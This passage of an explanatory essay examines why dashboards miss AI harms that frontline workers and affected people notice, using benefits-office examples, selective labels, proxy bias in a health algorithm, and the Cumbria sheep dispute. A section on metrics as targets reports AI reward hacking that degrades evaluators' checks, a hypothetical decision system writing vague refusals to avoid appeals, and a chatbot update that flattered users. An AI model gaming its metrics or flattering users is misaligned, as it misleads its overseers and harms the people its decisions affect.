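# Using affected people's local knowledge to detect harms from deployed AI

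## What is local knowledge, and what does a dashboard record?

People who work with an AI system or live with its decisions sometimes notice that it is causing harm before the organisation running it sees this in its statistics. Their accounts could help operators and regulators find faults early. But it is hard to know when to believe them, since people misremember and overgeneralise, and organisations have some good reasons to trust their own figures.

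A hypothetical caseworker in a county benefits office uses an AI system that reads claimants' documents and drafts decisions on how much they should get. On Monday she notices that it has mistaken a one-off payment of back wages for regular monthly income and proposed cutting the claimant's benefit. She sees the same mistake three more times by Friday. At the end of the month, head office publishes the system's error rate, which is 2%, the same as in the previous two months. The caseworker thinks something is wrong with the system, while her manager thinks nothing has changed because the rate is still 2%, and both have read their evidence correctly.

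The caseworker has *local knowledge*, which is what people know about a place, a task or a group from working or living in it, often without writing it down. She knows which employers in the county pay arrears in a lump sum and what their payslips look like. *Lay expertise* is narrower. It means real competence on a technical question in someone without formal credentials in it. She would have some if she worked out which payslip layouts the software misreads and why. Who counts as an expert is a long-running dispute.

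Her manager has a *formal metric*, a quantity defined in advance and computed the same way each time. In this office, auditors recheck a random 500 of the month's 10,000 drafts and divide the number of wrong ones by 500. A *dashboard* is the set of formal metrics that an operator or regulator watches to judge whether a system is working. This office's dashboard might also include the average waiting time and the number of appeals. It has no metric for back pay because its designers didn't think of back pay.

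### Who is in a position to notice

*Affected people* are all those whose lives a system touches, whether or not they use it. What they can notice depends on their position. The caseworker is a *frontline worker*, someone who uses the system's output or deals with its consequences in their daily work. She sees dozens of cases a week and can compare them, which is how she spotted a repetition, but she rarely learns what happened to a claimant afterwards.

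The claimant knows that the lump sum was back pay and that the rent went unpaid. But he sees only the decision in his own case, so he cannot tell a systematic fault from bad luck. He may not even know that software was involved.

Relatives and bystanders may never use the system or appear in its records. For example, a daughter may find her father's unopened benefit letters, or a pedestrian may step back from a driverless car that has come too close. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) defines the affected population about this broadly. For a chatbot, it can include users' loved ones, and for a tool that writes up doctors' appointments, it can include both patients and health workers.

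A *report* is one person's account of a specific bad experience with a specific system. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as recorded by an operator, a regulator or a database. Reports and incidents support different conclusions. Dai and colleagues point out that the public incident databases mostly hold news events about any AI system anywhere. One entry concerns New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which is evidence about the department's conduct but gives little information about when the software fails. Reports about a single system can show how that system behaves if enough of them accumulate, though one report usually can't, because a single bad experience need not mean a fault in the system. The caseworker's week could produce four reports, if she files them, and no incidents.

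### Why she may struggle to write it down

If head office asks the caseworker to explain how she spots a bad draft, she may find it hard. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that we know some things we cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she can ride well with a wrong theory of how she does it. People also recognise faces they cannot fully describe. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used the picture only as one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole (the face, the patient, the case file) and relies on the details without attending to them. He called this knowledge tacit. Diagnosis depends on it, so medical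 students who have learnt the symptoms from a textbook still have to learn to diagnose at the bedside.

Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. A caseworker or nurse who reports harm can likewise be right that something is wrong but mistaken about what signalled it, so an investigator who disproves her explanation has not yet shown that her alarm was unfounded. The experimenters knew which syllables led to shocks, but outside the laboratory a confident feeling that something is off may be tacit knowledge or may be nothing, and the person who has it cannot always tell which. Polanyi accepted that people can identify some of the details behind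 their tacit knowledge by turning their attention to them, and an interviewer could patiently help a caseworker do that.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that central economic planners could never gather knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. Such knowledge, he wrote, "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Making a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. In the benefits office, the error count rises by one whether a draft is wrong by two pounds or costs a family its rent.

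Hayek also noticed that aggregates are much steadier than the details beneath them. He attributed this to people constantly making adjustments, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", rather than to random changes cancelling out. Dashboards can miss these adjustments. If the auditors had sampled final letters instead of drafts, the count would have left out every mistake the caseworker caught and corrected, and the rate would have looked steady because of her work.

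Hayek thought that the person on the spot should not decide alone, because that person's knowledge is intimate but limited and someone has to supply the wider picture. The caseworker does not know whether forty other offices have the same problem or whether she has had an odd week. In the economy, Hayek argued, people learn of a shortage through prices, without needing to know its cause. Prices can't reveal a wrongly cut benefit in this way because the claimant cannot switch to another provider, so head office learns of the error only if somebody reports it.

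The political scientist James Scott brought many of these ideas together in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why grand official schemes fail. He uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill people acquire in situations that are broadly similar but never identical. According to legend, Squanto told the European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A farmer's almanac would instead give a date, such as May 20, which has to be adjusted for latitude, altitude and the direction of the slope. The growth of the oak leaves already reflects those local conditions. Scott adds that the maxim is probably an abridgement, since a prudent planter would have watched a whole sequence of signs, including the skunk cabbage, the returning blackbirds and the first mayflies, and waited if they disagreed. Similarly, a caseworker who types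 "check back pay" into a feedback form records one sign of a problem and leaves out the others they would look for.

Metis is deep but narrow. A ship's captain hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth because the pilot knows that port's currents and sandbars, though much of that knowledge would be useless in another port. People with metis also have a stake in the outcome. Scott contrasts the insurer of a merchant fleet, who can work with the probability of accidents, with the captain, who needs this one voyage to end safely. The manager with the 2% is in the insurer's position and can be content with a rate that would not reassure the claimant, who is in the captain's.

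Scott's examples are persuasive, perhaps too persuasive. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, the economist Paul Seabright objected that people have a strong bias towards stories in which the textbook is wrong, but forget it as soon as their children fall ill or they have to board an aeroplane. He thought Scott was telling such stories without noticing. The objection has force because a collection of cases in which local people were right cannot show how often they are right. Finding that out requires counting the cases in which they were wrong too.

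### Why institutions prefer numbers anyway

Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) compares local ways of naming people and places with official ones. Local names are precise enough for neighbours, while official names exist so that a stranger can identify the right person in any of many localities. Head office, regulators, judges and newspaper readers are all strangers in this sense, so numbers suit them.

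The historian Theodore Porter developed this into a general account of why officials quantify. His *Trust in Numbers* (first published in 1995) argues that the pressure towards quantitative rigour is political and social, and does not simply come from within science. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) summarises the argument. Tacit knowledge works best inside tightly knit groups, whose members know whom to trust, while quantification is a "technology of distance", suited to audiences far outside the group. A minister can compare 2% in one county with 3% in another without having met anyone in either. Quantification also protects the people who use it. An unelected official who decides by personal judgement invites the charge of favouritism, but can defend a decision made by following a rule.

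If Porter is right, the officials who rely most on numbers should be those whom others trust least, and his cases fit that prediction. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accountancy argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. They largely lost to regulators, who wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence.

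The US Army Corps of Engineers had a similar experience with dams. A 1936 law required it to show that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs, but at first its calculations could be loose. Then railways and power companies began to challenge its figures in Congress. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods and reached contradictory results, and their dispute lasted more than a decade. Disputes like this one led to uniform rules for measuring costs and benefits. In Porter's account, the engineers gave up discretion because their opponents forced them to.

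As this history shows, experts use numbers partly to protect themselves. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes from it the lesson that trust in figures may rest less on their solidity than on the needs of the experts and their clients. But the review also gives an example of what happens without numbers. British regulation had long relied on informal understandings among people who knew each other, and when "mad cow" disease spread through the country's cattle, the government had failed to set up a database of affected animals and herds.

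Another argument for monitoring from head office is that local people sometimes treat one another badly. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong described Anoup, a tenant in the time of the emperor Justinian. The emperor's officials could see little of what happened in the countryside, which left Anoup under his landlord's power. The landlord's hired soldiers beat tenants who displeased him, and he also headed the emperor's bureaucracy. Similarly, a claimant whose caseworker dislikes her has reason to welcome monitoring from head office. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, Porter said there may be room for a balance between impartiality and empathy, but he thought a public authority would find it hard to achieve.

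### Three quantities for judging an alarm

We need a few simple measures to say how well the caseworkers find harm. Suppose someone rechecks all 10,000 of the benefits office's drafts for the month and finds 200 wrong. Caseworkers across the county had flagged 100 drafts as wrong. These numbers are invented.

| | Draft was wrong | Draft was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker flagged it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
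| Nobody flagged it | 140 | 9,760 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that a detection method catches. The first column shows that the caseworkers caught 60 of 200 harms, so their sensitivity is 30%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct. The first row shows that 60 of the caseworkers' 100 flags were correct, so their positive predictive value is 60%. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a caseworker who flagged every draft would have 100% sensitivity, but 98% of her flags would be false.

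Positive predictive value also depends on how common the harm is, which people often forget. Suppose the system improves and only 100 drafts are wrong. Caseworkers who are exactly as sharp as before will now catch 30 of them and still raise about 40 false alarms, so their positive predictive value falls to about 43%. A manager might conclude that they had grown careless. (The likelihood ratio, which compares how often people raise an alarm when the harm is real and when it is not, avoids this trap.)

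The random audit, which checks 500 drafts, should find about 10 of the 200 wrong ones, a sensitivity of 5%, far lower than the caseworkers'. But it gets the overall error rate about right, at 10 in 500, or 2%, whereas dividing the 100 flags by the 10,000 drafts would give only 1%. The audit is therefore a good way to measure how much harm there is, even though it misses most individual cases.

The *denominator* is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, and dividing a count by it gives a rate. The rate depends heavily on which occasions one includes. Suppose 45 of the 60 correct flags concern back pay. That is 0.45% of all 10,000 drafts, which would hardly be noticeable on a dashboard. But if only 150 of the month's claimants had received any back pay, the system got at least 30% of those cases wrong. Someone has to search the operator's files for every claimant with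 back pay to learn that the right denominator is 150, and nobody is likely to think of doing that until a caseworker mentions the back pay errors.

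## Why do formal metrics miss harms that people on the ground notice?

The back-pay fault in the benefits office spoiled only 0.45% of all drafts, but at least 30% of the drafts it could affect. The auditors did nothing wrong in missing it, because an overall error rate always hides a fault confined to so few drafts. An organisation can compute a metric correctly and still miss a harm in at least five other ways.

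### Large harms to small groups

Suppose an agency uses AI to make 100,000 decisions a month, and 2% of them are wrong. A software update then raises the error rate from 2% to 22% for a group of 1,000 people, such as seasonal farm workers whose income arrives in bursts. Wrong decisions for that group rise from 20 to 220 a month. The agency's total rises from 2,000 to 2,200, so its overall error rate only moves from 2% to 2.2%.

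The agency can't see even that small change directly, because it estimates the error rate by auditing 1,000 random decisions a month. The estimate varies by chance, and its *standard error*, the typical size of its difference from the true rate, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. That is more than twice the change the auditors would need to detect. If the agency investigates whenever they find 29 or more errors, it will investigate in about 3% of normal months and about 8% of months after the update. On average, the fault would last about a year before an audit led to an investigation.

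A caseworker who handles 40 of the group's cases in a month would expect 0.8 errors at the old error rate of 2%, but at the new rate she sees about nine. If the rate were still 2%, nine or more errors in 40 cases would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. She has looked at far fewer decisions than the auditors, but all 40 of hers come from the affected group, compared with only about ten of theirs.

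The caseworker's advantage depends on which cases reach her. If the agency assigned cases at random, she would have to handle about 4,000 to meet 40 farm workers, so she needs to work in a farming district or be the person to whom colleagues pass farm workers' cases. She also has to identify the wrong decisions correctly.

A subtler worry is that people spot patterns after the fact. A caseworker who can group her cases in many ways will eventually find a group that looks odd. Nine errors in 40 is still strong evidence, because even if 1,000 caseworkers each checked 1,000 possible groupings, chance would produce a result that extreme somewhere only about 8% of the time. Three errors in 40 would be much weaker evidence, because about one caseworker in 22 would see that many by luck alone.

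### Why not break the figures down by group?

The agency could compute a separate error rate for each group, which works well once it knows which group to look at. If it audited 200 farm workers' cases, it would find about 44 errors instead of four. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends comprehensive analyses of this kind, partly because some problems affect only people with a particular combination of characteristics.

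But the number of groups grows quickly when facts are combined. Suppose the files hold 20 yes-or-no facts about each claimant. Single facts define 40 groups, pairs of facts define another 760, and sets of three define another 9,120. If the agency tests all 9,920 groups every month, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it will get about 500 false alarms a month.

Statisticians usually deal with this by requiring stronger evidence the more groups they test. Under that standard, if the monthly audit includes ten farm workers' decisions, at least five would have to be wrong for the audit to report a finding. Even at an error rate of 22%, that happens only about 5% of the time. The caseworker's nine errors in 40 decisions would easily meet the same standard.

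The agency could audit more decisions, but it can't audit enough in each of 9,920 groups. The files may also lack the relevant fact, just as the benefits office had no field for back pay. Breaking down the figures is therefore a good way to confirm a suspicion about a group, but it is much less useful for forming one. Agencies already have ample reason to suspect problems related to some characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, so they have no excuse for waiting until a caseworker complains before checking those.

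### Outcomes that nobody records

Many systems decide who gets something, and the organisation then learns what happened only to the people who got it. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays a loan, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the true outcome they check a prediction against. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that met the problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and content moderation.

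A formal metric can make a bad system look excellent if it covers only some of the system's decisions. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 benefit applications, approving 7,000 and refusing 3,000. The auditors worry about overpayment, so they check only the approvals and find that 1% are wrong. If 600 of the refused applicants were eligible, the true error rate is 6.7%, and about nine in ten of the errors are among the refusals, which nobody checks. Many of those 600 people know they qualify, but the only data on wrongful refusals come from appeals. These data are poor because some eligible people never appeal and some ineligible people do.

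*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcome, one harder to recover than the other. In the easier case, the outcome exists for everyone but is hidden from the decision-maker. An applicant was either eligible or not, so the agency could find out by reopening a random sample of refusals. In the harder case, the outcome exists only if the person is accepted. Nobody can look up whether someone would have repaid a loan that the bank never made. The bank could lend to some applicants it would normally reject, which costs money. It could also use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but this works only as well as the model predicts for people whose outcomes it has never seen. The paper also warns that comparing groups only among accepted people is naive. If a bank rejects all but the safest applicants from one neighbourhood, its borrowers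 there will repay very well, however many other good applicants it refused.

### Proxies that stand in for the outcome

When an outcome is hard to measure, organisations measure something related to it instead. A well-known AI example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The programmes are for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

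The algorithm treated Black and White patients almost alike when judged by cost. Among patients with a middling risk score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A dashboard that compared predicted with actual costs would have shown little racial difference.

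A patient can be very ill and still have low medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments around work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Someone who skips appointments because she can't take time off work knows that her low medical bills don't mean she is healthy. An accurate prediction of her costs will still rank her below a healthier patient who sees a specialist every month.

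Comparing the product with its competitors wouldn't have helped either. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms of this type, it also scored their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Metrics that become targets

A metric can also start out sound and become misleading because people act on it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Campbell's law*, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff achieved good, accurate figures by concentrating on the clients who were easiest to place and neglecting those who most needed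 help.

AI systems can behave in the same way if their training rewards a measurable score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an AI agent whose evaluators can check only some aspects of its work. The agent shifts effort from unchecked aspects to checked ones. The paper calls this the Goodhart regime, and here the evaluators can improve matters by checking more. In what it calls the Campbell regime, the agent also produces work that is harder to assess, so the evaluation itself gets worse. The paper conjectures that a capable enough agent might degrade the checks faster than its evaluators could improve them.

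Suppose a developer trains a system to write benefit decisions that lead to few appeals. The system could achieve this by deciding more cases correctly, or by writing refusals so vague that claimants see no grounds for appeal. The number of appeals would fall either way, but a welfare adviser who reads the letters will soon notice the difference. Training can similarly push chatbots to please their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in tests but flattered users.

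### Harms that nobody imagined

Someone has to think of a metric before it can be computed, so a dashboard covers the harms its designers expected. Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policies. The usual figures on response times and completed conversations could have looked normal that day.

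The airline could have added such a check. Bajaj calls this incidental blindness, where a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. In structural blindness, no calculation on the data available to the operator could reveal the failure, so the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as people's judgement of the output. Reports suggest a monitor to build in the first case and may be the only warning in the second.

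Bajaj also cites a system whose measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five successive evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level. Someone who read its answers every day would probably have noticed how alike they had become, without being able to point to a wrong one.

Bajaj classified 36 documented AI failures from court papers, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and judged 53% of them to be silent, meaning that monitoring missed them and they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. With so few cases, the true share in such records could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The records are also a skewed sample. Failures that monitoring catches within minutes rarely end up in court, which inflates the figure, but the records also omit failures that nobody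 has noticed, which lowers it.

Research on evaluating AI agents suggests where formal metrics have gaps. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on the subject. It found technical measures such as accuracy and speed in 83% of them, and measures of how people fared with the system, such as trust and usability, in 30%. Only 5% tracked anything over time. A company's internal metrics may be broader, but a team that takes its metrics from the research literature will have the same gaps.

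The harms AI causes also change over time. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) sorted 214 workplace incidents from a public database by the traits of the AI systems involved. Incidents involving systems that were too fast declined over the years, while those involving systems that were too imaginative began to appear as generative AI spread. A language model did the sorting, and because most of the incidents came from news stories, part of the trend may reflect what journalists found interesting. Even so, metrics chosen for older systems can miss newer harms. For example, a law firm that bought software ten years ago to search documents faster had no reason to count invented court cases.

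### Errors that workers repair

People fix the mistakes of many AI systems, as when a caseworker corrects drafts before the letters go out, and this can make a weak system look strong.

Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University's hospital, estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is hard to spot early. *Repairing Innovation*, a Data & Society study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, followed its introduction. The system showed its alerts on a tablet to a rapid response nurse, who telephoned the patient's emergency doctor. Royer (2020), who summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that these calls were awkward because nurses were raising a diagnosis with doctors, against the usual hierarchy, about patients the nurses had not seen. The system could flag a patient as at risk but could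 not show why, and some doctors felt that it intruded on their judgement.

Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how nurses made a hospital's sepsis software work. They used what they knew of the team's schedules and found ways to pass on a risk score without annoying the person who had to act on it. Hospital managers reported that care for sepsis patients had improved dramatically, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the software's alerts or from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis fresh in the doctors' minds. A patient-outcome metric would be the same in both cases. The difference would matter a great deal to another hospital that bought the software and didn't assign any nurses to it.

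Elish and Watkins raised this as a question but did not settle it. Settling it would have required a comparison, for example with nurses making reminder calls without the software. Elish also co-authored *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the development team's own account of the system, so she was not a complete outsider.

*Pseudo-Automation* (2024) mentions humbler examples of this kind of repair, in which workers mop up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind or straighten bottles so that a recycling robot can pick them up. The researchers who first described these cases called the work *patchwork*. They also observed, as *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) notes, that patchwork hides both the machine's shortcomings and the worker who makes up for them. If someone straightens every bottle, the robot's success rate is weak evidence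 of how well it handles crooked ones.

When workers compensate for an AI system's problems, they sometimes create a new harm that the metrics miss. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers for a South Korean minibus service in which AI decides who shares a vehicle and in what order to drop them off. The drivers apologised for detours they had not chosen and made up plausible explanations for them. Some took shortcuts, and one said he started speeding when delays built up. His speeding makes an unrealistic schedule look realistic, and a punctuality figure will not show any danger to pedestrians. The vehicle's log may show that a driver left the route but not why, so the operator could mistake an attempt to fix a problem for disobedience. The study relied on interviews at a single service and did not examine the logs.

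Affected people make repairs too. *Data Patching* (2026) describes a man whose passport application got stuck at a verification step, although he had handed in the right documents. He made an informal payment and the application moved forward. The official record would show a completed application, but the next applicant faced the same obstacle.

### Harms that only statistics can find

Some harms can't be seen from any one desk or bedside, so examples like these don't show that the person on the spot always sees more. Seabright criticized Scott for habitually drawing that conclusion from such examples.

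Caseworkers are best at noticing large harms concentrated among the people they serve, but small harms spread over everyone are easier to detect with statistics. If an update at the agency with 100,000 decisions a month raised everyone's error rate from 2% to 2.5%, it would produce 500 extra wrong decisions a month, compared with 200 in the farm workers' case. A caseworker with 40 cases would expect one error instead of 0.8, a difference too small for her to notice. A single monthly audit probably wouldn't reveal the change either. But six months of audits cover 6,000 decisions and have a standard error of 0.18 points, so a half-point increase would stand out.

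Other harms are large but only show up in a comparison that nobody on the ground can make. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount that when outside researchers tested a widely used sepsis warning system from the software company Epic, it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A nurse can tell that there are too many alerts, but to measure the share of sepsis cases the system misses, someone has to find every patient who had sepsis, including those who never triggered an alert.

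The health-cost algorithm is an even clearer case. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained risk scores, medical records, laboratory results and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

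The researchers simulated how this affected admission to the programme. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Hardly anyone involved could have seen this. A patient who never heard from the programme would not know that she had a score, let alone that a healthier person had the same one. A family doctor with 2,000 patients might have 60 above the threshold, about 11 of them Black. To detect the bias, the doctor would have to compare the average number of illnesses among those 11 with the average among the other 49, and have some reason to do so.

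Doctors could correct the algorithm case by case. The hospital referred everyone who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who could look at the patient's records and consider enrolling them. Of the patients who were enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, but even with access to patients' records, the doctors did not undo much of the bias.

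However, the statistics revealed this bias only after someone realised that cost was a poor stand-in for illness and obtained the illness data. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains why this step is hard to automate. If an algorithm's training data record an outcome wrongly for one group, the same data can't show whether the groups really differ or the records are biased. Investigators usually have to consult people who know the field, and they can sometimes check the recorded outcome against a different measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

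After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients at the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then trained the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, without changing the rest of the method, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the change in a later version of the product. The experiment used past data, so it doesn't show how hospitals' patients have fared since.

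*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that more data can make an algorithm worse when it learns from a proxy, contrary to common belief. For example, an extra piece of information can help an algorithm predict what a patient will cost but make it worse at identifying who is ill.

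## What happened when farmers and residents contradicted official measurements?

In two disputes, local people noticed a problem and told officials that their figures or forecasts were wrong. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, did this after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and residents of Flint, Michigan, did it after their city changed its water supply in 2014. Neither dispute involved AI, but both are documented well enough to check who was right about what.

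### The three-week ban in Cumbria

According to *The Golem at Large*, a book about disputed science and technology, thunderstorms brought radioactive material down on Britain's uplands six days after the Chernobyl accident. It included caesium, which gets into grass and then into the sheep that eat it. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June 1986 the agriculture minister banned the movement and sale of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists expected the lambs' radioactivity to fall below the limit within three weeks. A ban that short would have cost the hill farmers little, since few of their lambs are ready to sell before late August. When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

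*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, gives the fullest account of the farmers' side. He and his colleagues interviewed more than 50 people, including farmers, farmers' wives, officials and scientists. Wynne also wrote about the case in a 1989 article and a 1996 essay. At first the ban covered about 500 Cumbrian farms. Within three months the government had reduced this to a crescent of 150 farms, which were still restricted when Wynne wrote the 1992 paper. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

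The three-week forecast used a model of how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, where it binds to the soil and plant roots cannot take it up. Lambs would therefore eat contaminated grass only once, after the rain. But the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the roots drew it back into the grass and the lambs ate it again. Scientists had studied this kind of soil only for physical properties such as erosion, and they applied the clay result to the peat without realising it.

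As far as Wynne reports, no farmer predicted that the peat would keep the caesium in circulation either. The scientists found their mistake through their own monitoring, when the readings stayed high and they looked for the reason over the next two years. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and warned the government, but that its advisers had ignored them.

The farmers did know how a hill farm works. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for longer, so that the caesium picked up on the fells could decline. Valley grass is so scarce that, as one farmer said, it would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would carry over into the next year's lambs. Another farmer recalled an official suggesting straw as a feed, and said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it. Some farmers who followed the advice to wait lost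 their compensation because they had not sold their lambs within the set period.

### The fenced sheep

In the best-known episode, scientists ran a field trial to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the pasture would bind the caesium. They spread different amounts on different plots, fenced sheep into the plots, and compared them with sheep on land without bentonite. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming open fell and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but according to Wynne, they later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

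The farmers' prediction came true, but the cause is less certain. In a 1989 paper, the scientists acknowledged the weight loss but suggested that the bentonite might be responsible. Wynne objects that they overlooked the fences. Data on the sheep from the untreated plots could help settle this, but Wynne does not report their weights. If those sheep lived behind the same fences and lost as much weight as the others, the fences were probably the cause. If they stayed healthy, the bentonite probably was. Even so, the scientists could have tested the farmers' warning cheaply by fencing in a few sheep beforehand.

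The farmers also saw how officials produced their numbers. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radioactivity test. The tester measured those animals again, and only three failed. Sheep jump about during the test, so a second reading is reasonable. But retesting only the sheep that failed can lower the number of failures but not raise it, because nobody rechecks the sheep that passed by mistake.

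### Where did the caesium come from?

The crescent of restricted farms lay next to Sellafield, a nuclear fuel complex formerly called Windscale. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium over much the same area, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Many farmers came to believe that the contamination had really come from Sellafield.

Scientists replied that they could identify the source of the caesium from the ratio of two forms, caesium-137 and caesium-134. Nuclear fuel produces both, but caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises with age. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. For at least a year, scientists told public meetings that the ratio ruled out Sellafield as the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium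 came from Chernobyl and the rest came from "other sources", including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The question was what proportion of the contamination came from each source, although the word "fingerprint" suggests a yes-or-no answer. If half the radioactivity in a sample came from Chernobyl and half from Sellafield, the isotope ratio would be about 3.7 to one. That is much closer to Chernobyl's two to one than to Sellafield's ten to one, so someone who picked the nearer match would miss the half that came from Sellafield.

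Some of the caesium therefore "was here before", as some farmers thought, although those who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. Sellafield's exact share remained unresolved because the figure for "other sources" combined the 1957 fire with weapons fallout. Retellings in which Sellafield is the true culprit go beyond this evidence.

Some of the farmers' evidence was weak. One said that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the fells where the radioactive hot spots were. Wynne calls this idea apparently unfounded, but adds that scientists recognised that low cloud can deposit radioactivity directly on hillsides. Other farmers asked the ministry for pre-1986 measurements from the fell tops. It sent them figures from after the accident, and then earlier ones from the coastal lowlands. Some farmers suspected a cover-up, but the ministry may never have taken any measurements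 on the fell tops before 1986.

The farmers had a better reason for doubting the experts, who had confidently said that there would be no effects and then that the ban would last three weeks. Having been wrong twice without admitting it, the experts deserved less trust the third time, although their mistakes are not evidence of where the caesium came from. Wynne explains the distrust more broadly, as the farmers' defence of their identity as specialists against experts who did not recognise their skill. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questioned how much this interpretation adds. The failed forecasts alone would explain much of the distrust.

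### What did Flint's residents notice?

Flint is a poor industrial city that used to buy treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. In April 2014, under a state-appointed emergency manager, it switched to the Flint River to save money. According to *Getting Serious about Useful Chemistry Learning*, a paper about chemistry teaching, the city's water administrator warned that the local treatment plant wasn't ready, but officials ignored such objections. Soon after the switch, residents noticed that their water smelled and tasted wrong.

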